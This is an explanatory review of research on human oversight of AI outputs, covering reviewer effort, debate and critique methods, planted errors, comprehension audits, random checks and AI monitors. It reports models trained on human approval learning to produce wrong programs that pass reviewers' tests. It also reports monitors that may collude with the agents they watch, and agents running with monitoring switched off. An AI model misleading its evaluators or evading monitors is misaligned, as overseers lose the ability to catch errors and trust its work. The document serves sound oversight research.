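Reviewers made at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on answers in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Overreliance rose because the errors had become harder to detect. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass every test a reviewer wrote, and they were also harder to read.

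Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training process had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. When they fixed these problems and used a newer AI model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human trial. They still accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

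In Xing's terms, a reward model that isn't given the story has an attention multiplier close to zero, so it can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. The original experiment may therefore show what happens when nobody checks the source, rather than what ordinary RLHF does. This interpretation is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues used the newer model but kept the stories short, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

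### What scalable oversight changes for the reviewer

Scalable oversight methods are meant to improve human judgments, and the checking rule can help predict when they will. A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *S* > *k*. When a reviewer compares two answers, *p* is the chance that the one that looks better is worse.

| Method | How it could encourage checking | How it could discourage or weaken checking |
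| --- | --- | --- |
| AI critique | Points to a possible error, which lowers *k* and raises *d* | The reviewer looks only where the critic points |
| Debate | An opponent exposes errors, which raises *d*. If neither side is a safe default, *p* is high | Two arguments take longer to read than one, which raises *k* |
| Splitting a task into parts | Each part takes less effort, which lowers *k*, and may be easier to judge, which raises *d* | Each part is less likely to contain the error, which lowers *p* |
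| AI-assisted rating | Finds the evidence, which lowers *k*, or sends people only doubtful cases, which raises *p* | The AI's verdict gives the reviewer something to copy |

None of these methods changes *S*, the reviewer's own stake. A reviewer who faces no consequences for choosing the wrong answer may not read even a very good critique.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions, judged an AI's answers, or judged an AI's critiques of answers. On one set of maths questions, they were right 53% of the time when judging answers and 56% when judging critiques, while the AI's own answers were right 46% of the time. On an English exam, people took 22.4 minutes to answer the questions and 15.5 minutes to judge critiques, and on maths they also became more confident. Critiques may have made checking easier, but people who just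 accepted what the critic wrote would also have been faster and more confident, so time alone can't show whether they were checking.

OpenAI's AI critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

**Debate.** Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and no gain with consultancy, but the debate group started about ten points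 lower, so it had more room to improve. A further gain on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance.

Consultancy may also be too easy a baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially bad when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. But the comparison does capture one real danger, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

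These debate studies measured accuracy and confidence, but none appears to have measured the reviewer's mental effort. This is a serious gap because a reviewer can pick a winner after reading only the opening lines. Jain and colleagues tested a short form of debate that showed reviewers one AI argument on each side. Reviewers did no better than with no help, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong, and the researchers suggest that reviewers may have ignored the arguments. AISI's agenda also lists a newer method, prover–estimator debate, that nobody had tested with people.

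Splitting a task into smaller parts can make checking less worthwhile. With the illustrative $20 stake and 60% detection probability, checking an output with a 5% error rate is worth $0.60 and costs $0.30 in effort. If someone splits the output into ten parts, and the error is equally likely to be in any of them, checking one part is worth $0.06. A tenth of the original effort costs $0.03, so the reviewer should still check. But if getting started on each part adds $0.04, the cost rises to $0.07 and the reviewer should skip them all.

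A small trial found no clear benefit from dividing an AI tool's work into stages. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), 18 people each did six data-analysis tasks with a tool that worked in one go, in phases or step by step. They declared a task finished while problems remained 13 times when the tool worked in one go, 10 times with phases and 8 times with steps, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Completion time and ratings of how easy the work was did not differ significantly either.

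*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested fact-checks broken into visible steps, with an AI that was right on 70% of the tasks. Jain and colleagues, summarizing this line of work, report that such steps can reduce blind overreliance but may also make people reject correct advice. Reviewers can also miss some errors when they check parts separately. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten research papers that support the same conclusion but share a mistaken assumption. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still put far too much trust in the ten together.

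**AI-assisted rating.** In the most informative trials, run by Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Letting the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and sending the other 280 to people raised accuracy to 89.3%.

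This kind of sorting changes *p* for the reviewer. The AI misjudged about 12% of all the sentences but about 40% of the 280 doubtful ones, so checking its verdict on a doubtful sentence was worth about three times as much as checking one at random. The published figures imply that the AI also misjudged roughly 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, which nobody checked.

Jain and colleagues also varied what the AI showed reviewers on the doubtful sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was wrong, people who saw only this evidence did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but caused overreliance when it was wrong. The checking rule would predict this, since reviewers given only evidence can skip the search but must still reach a verdict, while those also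 given a verdict can skip both.

As reviewers gained practice, their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Sorting combined with evidence had earlier reached 91.3% accuracy, but practice may explain part of that result because the researchers compared it with judgments from an earlier round.

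Experts can miss many errors even when their task is to check the AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. By the signal detection formulas, their sensitivity was about 1.1 and their criterion about 0.7. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but objected to 29% of correct ratings. Experts who accepted some ratings without looking would produce similar figures, though, so we can't tell from these results whether the experts were lenient or inattentive.

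Studies of assisted rating have come closest to measuring effort. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares people who check AI answers against a full article, three selected passages or an AI explanation, and records their time, accuracy and self-reported workload. Jain and colleagues found that people were more accurate with evidence, but this doesn't show whether the evidence made checking easier or just gave them more to read. Effort discounting experiments with and without the evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

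## Designs that keep checking worth the effort

A reviewer has reason to check an output when the product of the error rate, the probability of detecting an error and the reviewer's stake exceeds the effort of checking. Designers can change any of these four quantities, as well as how tired reviewers get and how many outputs they receive. Mitchell and colleagues collected more than 20 methods for keeping reviewers engaged and sorted them into six categories. The last column of the table relates each category to the checking rule.

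| Category | Examples | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view first, or say what evidence would change their minds | Makes it harder to approve without thinking |
| Decision design | Agents submit a finished unit of work instead of single steps, and software checks whatever needs no judgment | Lowers the checking cost and the number of items |
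| Behavioural monitoring | Organisations track review times and plant known errors | Gives reviewers more errors to find, and raises their stake if the results have consequences |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is flagging | Raises the detection probability |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Limits fatigue |
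| Role design | Employers choose competent reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, and drop targets for volume | Raises the detection probability and the stake |

Mitchell and colleagues drew these methods from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested them together on people who review AI agents. They do give a good reason to combine the methods, which is that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits work even when a reviewer's judgment has slipped, while a question on the screen helps only if the reviewer is alert enough to think about it.

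### Cheaper checks and second reviewers

The experiments with mazes and fact-checking give the best evidence that easier checks reduce overreliance. Batching is one way to make checks easier. A developer who approves 30 commands separately, at eight seconds each, spends four minutes without seeing the whole change. Reading the finished change once might take half as long. But some commands will already have taken effect by then, so batching suits work that the user can undo.

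A tool that makes checking easier may also steer reviewers away from errors it doesn't highlight. Designers can limit this by showing evidence without a verdict, which led to less overreliance in the fact-checking trials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, and having each layer pass on the evidence the next one needs. People then spend their time only on questions a test can't settle.

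A second reviewer can improve the odds of finding an error, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest one for consequential actions, but sharing responsibility can weaken each person's reason to check. Suppose two reviewers each have the illustrative $20 stake, 60% detection probability and $0.30 checking cost, and each loses the $20 only when an error gets past both. If both check everything, they catch 84% of errors. But when one reviewer checks, the other's check matters only for the 40% of errors that the first one misses, so it is worth making only if the error rate is above 6.25%, instead of 2.5%.

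When the error rate is below 6.25%, each reviewer would rather leave the work to the other. If they can't agree on who checks, the stable outcome is for each to check just often enough that the other is indifferent between checking and skipping. At an error rate of 4%, each checks about 63% of outputs, and together they catch 61% of errors, barely more than the 60% that one reviewer would catch alone. At 3%, each checks about 28%, and together they catch only 31% of errors, about half of what one reviewer would catch alone.

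Colleagues who feel responsible to each other may do better than this calculation suggests. An employer can avoid the problem by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer and scoring each reviewer separately on planted errors, so that neither gains from the other's work.

A second reviewer also needs to catch errors that the first one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would add work for anyone checking the combined list.

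### Raising the stake with comprehension audits

Making reviewers accountable can give them a greater stake in checking without a bonus. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The paper proposes using accountability at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and an approval no longer shows that anyone understood it.

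In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the team responsible. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

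The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process they followed, and be familiar with the results. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has corrected the shortfall. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force during an appeal.

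A fairly small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose work that looks risky.

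The incentive for each individual is less certain. If a company produces 850 pieces of work a quarter and auditors examine 17, each piece has a 2% chance of an audit. If understanding a piece properly takes an extra two hours, worth $120 to the person doing it, failing an audit must feel as bad as losing $6,000 to justify the effort. A paused release could easily cost the company more than that, but Bodkin and colleagues want no disciplinary action or effect on performance reviews, so that people answer honestly. The individual would then face only embarrassment, a delayed project and pressure from colleagues. That may be enough in a small team that cares about its release, but nobody has yet tried these audits.

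Bodkin and colleagues answer several other objections. Short notice and follow-up questions should make cramming hard. Blame shouldn't fall on a scapegoat, because the team answers collectively and the company bears the consequences. Companies might choose lenient auditors or weaken the audits to keep up with rivals, and the strongest remedy would be a legal requirement for audits by someone the company did not choose. The audits are also limited because people can understand a design well and still miss a silent defect in the code.

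Their evidence that understanding is declining comes from public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes in which the researchers detected no AI use. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, but across far more code, which would suggest they lack time more than willingness.

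### Planting errors for reviewers to find

When real errors are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Airports now use it widely, in a system called threat image projection.

An X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the machine added an image. If it did, the screener must examine the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who misses an added image also gets a message (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

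Projections can also raise screeners' stake in checking. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who find too few projections, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. This incentive stays the same however rare real threats become, as with the sentinel items in the employer's problem.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners' detection rate for projections rose during that time. Training, experience or better hiring could explain the rise, but so could familiarity with the images, because the machines drew on libraries of only about 1,000. The study had no comparison group without projections, so it can't show whether projections improved the detection of real threats.

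The study does show that projection scores help predict how well screeners find real items. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past screeners. The screeners found 79% of them. Those whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the projections than of the real items. An organisation should therefore use such scores to compare reviewers or notice a decline, and expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

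An experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained screeners provides better evidence that extra targets improve detection. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that banned items were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. Screeners found more of them in the fourth set and kept some of this improvement in the last. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the fourth set came late.

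Planting errors of one kind may do little to help reviewers find other kinds. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a phone game about baggage screening. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that players found 30 very rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Half of the searches contained something to find, so players had plenty of reason to look. An organisation therefore needs to plant every kind of error it worries about.

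Screeners may spot the planted threat images because some look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because of a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because they thought no terrorist would put a weapon there. Only 8% of projections onto bags were judged unrealistic, compared with 65% of those onto loose items in a tray.

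Even a fake-looking gun rewards a screener for looking at the picture, but screeners may learn to look for faults in the fake images instead of for weapons. Projecting more of the images onto bags would help, but Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some on trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. Where screeners can't see the real bag, another remedy is to prepare complete images and inspect them in advance. Reviewers of AI outputs usually see only what is on the screen, so an organisation could prepare whole outputs in the same way, starting from errors its AI has made.

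If a screener misses a projected image of a bomb, nobody is harmed, because the bomb exists only on the screen. Physical test items are riskier. In 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. A dog found them, but according to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, its handler removed one batch, got called to another job and forgot the second. The passenger flew to Dublin and, RTÉ reported, unknowingly took the explosives home.

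The equivalent in AI review would be a planted security flaw that a reviewer approves and the company then releases. To prevent this, the altered version should exist only in the review tool, and software should withdraw it whether or not the reviewer approves it. The reviewer then has to examine the original output, which may contain a real error. Developers who train models on reviewers' choices must also remove the planted items from the data, because any that reviewers approved would otherwise count as examples of good work.

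Bainbridge objected that operators would stop trusting a system that often failed artificially. Telling reviewers about each planted error right after their verdict largely answers this, because they can ignore the planted errors when they judge the AI. They will also learn how rare real errors are, but this does little harm if they can't recognise a planted error before giving their verdict. However, Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback may lead screeners to assume a bag is safe once they are told that no fake threat was projected, and they recommend frequent covert tests as well.

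Getting useful scores from planted errors also takes time. Buser and colleagues found that comparing groups of screeners took roughly 100 projections per person, and that fair decisions about individuals would take about 160 to 320. A code reviewer who handles 20 changes a day, with errors planted in 5% of them, would see one planted error a day and need 100 working days to reach 100. Natural errors would be less informative. At an error rate of 2%, as Jarmak's example illustrates, a sample of 100 outputs contains about two errors, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Someone also has to collect the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2016 that airports had not sent all of theirs to the national database, although policy required it.

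Researchers already test AI monitors with planted failures. But Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose reporting the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. They warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. But that suspicion also helps with motivation, since a reviewer who thinks any output could be a test has a reason to check them all.

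### Rest and rotation

Baggage screening also provides evidence about fatigue. A newsletter by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes, and their detection rate then fell faster. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

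A code reviewer who changed tasks that often would spend much of the day working out what each program does. It makes more sense to rotate reviewers when they finish a change, and to give them an earlier break if they miss a planted error, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The laboratory evidence on breaks is mixed, so an organisation should compare how well reviewers detect errors before and after them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dividing long tasks into shifts, but then each person must be clearly responsible for a particular part, or the problem of the two reviewers returns.

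### Spending limited time on fewer outputs

The remaining option is to check fewer outputs and check them properly. For example, a reviewer might have 200 minutes for 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. That is enough time to glance at every output for 12 seconds or to check 50 of them for four minutes each. If a glance catches 15% of the errors it covers, glancing at everything would catch 1.5 errors on average. A screening tool can rank the outputs by risk. If its riskiest 50 include six of the errors and a four-minute check catches 80% of those, checking only these 50 would catch 4.8 on average.

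| Use of the 200 minutes | Errors among the outputs examined | Errors found on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glance at all 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Check 50 at random | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Check the 50 riskiest | 6 | 4.8 |
| Check the 40 riskiest and 10 others at random | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The last row assumes that the six errors are spread evenly over the riskiest 50.

Screening also gives the reviewer more reason to make an effort. With $20 at stake, a four-minute check is worth $0.16 on a random output and $1.92 on one of the 50 riskiest, 12% of which are wrong. But the reviewer needs to know that the screened outputs are riskier, which may be why Yan's filter for permission requests did not improve checking.

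Random checks find the fewest errors, but they are the only checks in the table that allow a fair estimate of the overall error rate. One day's sample of 50 gives a very rough estimate, because the reviewer has a two-in-three chance of finding no errors, and finding none rules out only error rates above about 7%. After 20 days, the reviewer will have found about eight errors in 1,000 outputs, which puts the rate at about 1%, give or take 0.4 percentage points.

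The screen fails badly if it cannot detect one kind of error. Suppose the four errors outside the riskiest 50 are all omissions, such as a missing safety test, and the tool detects only mistakes in what is there. The reviewer will never see an omission, however carefully they check, and 40 will get through in ten days. The reviewer's record will still look excellent. If developers improve the tool using the errors that reviewers find, it will continue to miss omissions. This is a realistic danger, because the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions.

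Ten random checks a day would eventually expose the blind spot, but the reviewer would find an omission only about once in 30 days and would miss about one more error a day as a result of the random checks. Planting a few omissions and seeing where the tool ranks them would reveal the problem the same day, but only if somebody had thought of omissions. Random checks are still needed to find the kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

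**Examining random decisions at length.** Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took random checking much further in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever an AI system needs human approval, there is a very small chance, such as one in 100,000, that it consults a person. That person gets the relevant context and can think for hours, even if the answer arrives long after the decision. In every case, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and treats the prediction as the real answer.

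One person can then oversee a huge number of decisions without rushing any of them. A group could also take that person's place. Christiano would still consult people, both to keep them in practice and to give the system examples of their judgments so it can predict new ones. To test whether the method is ready, he suggests that developers record the context of some decisions and see whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts what people conclude after long deliberation.

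This arrangement gives the reviewer's effort much more influence, since each answer affects many later predictions. But it doesn't change the reviewer's stake, and most of the sampled decisions will be unremarkable. A bigger weakness is that the reviewer will probably miss rare disasters. Out of ten million decisions, the reviewer would see about 100. If one decision in 10,000 were catastrophic, there would be 1,000 catastrophic decisions, and a 99% chance that the reviewer saw none of them. The system would have to predict the reviewer's objection from other things it knew about people. Christiano argues that a capable AI could do this, just as someone told to "be careful with those boxes" knows not to drop them. He accepts that a weaker predictor would make errors that a person would have caught, and that no form of oversight works if the system has a motive to evade it.

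Anthropic staff read only a tiny share of its agents' transcripts, and they don't choose that share at random. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, from a total the researchers estimate at 50 to 100 million. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. This is a good way to find known kinds of trouble, but it can't reveal what the monitors miss. Reading even ten random transcripts a week as well would start to provide an independent, though very rough, estimate of what they miss.

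### Passing routine approval to automated checks

If people mostly approve routine requests without reading them, it may be better to stop asking for approval. The planted-command test, in which Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers, supports this. Asking also slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

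*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes that an agent ask for consent only when a step is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects someone other than the user. The agent has to ask before a payment or message goes out, while the person can still stop it.

Software is also better suited to repetitive checks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks a working AI system every day for each known kind of plausible-looking failure. Such failures had previously gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. But people are still needed to notice failures the program was not built to find. When the researchers tried it on four of these, it found none. People had noticed about 70% of the past incidents while using the system, and ordinary tests had caught almost none of the plausible-looking failures.

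Bodkin and colleagues oppose replacing human understanding with AI review until someone shows that AI review is adequate. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches, or even collude with it, and note that OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring switched off. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found clear evidence of an independent check on the agent's work in only four. Companies may have such checks without describing them, but outsiders can't currently tell.

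These objections are strongest for new kinds of failure and for decisions with serious consequences. They are a weaker defence of routine prompts, because a person who approves without reading doesn't protect anyone against the failures a monitor misses. Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the commands its classifier missed. Replacing routine prompts therefore seems reasonable for actions that users can undo, provided the organisation spends some of the saved time on random checks and on planting errors to test the software.

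Reviewers also need the means to act on what they find. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At 50 reviews a week, clearing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take almost two years. Reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but an organisation that hands routine approval to software still needs people ready to review a surge of flags, and someone with the authority to stop the agents during the review.
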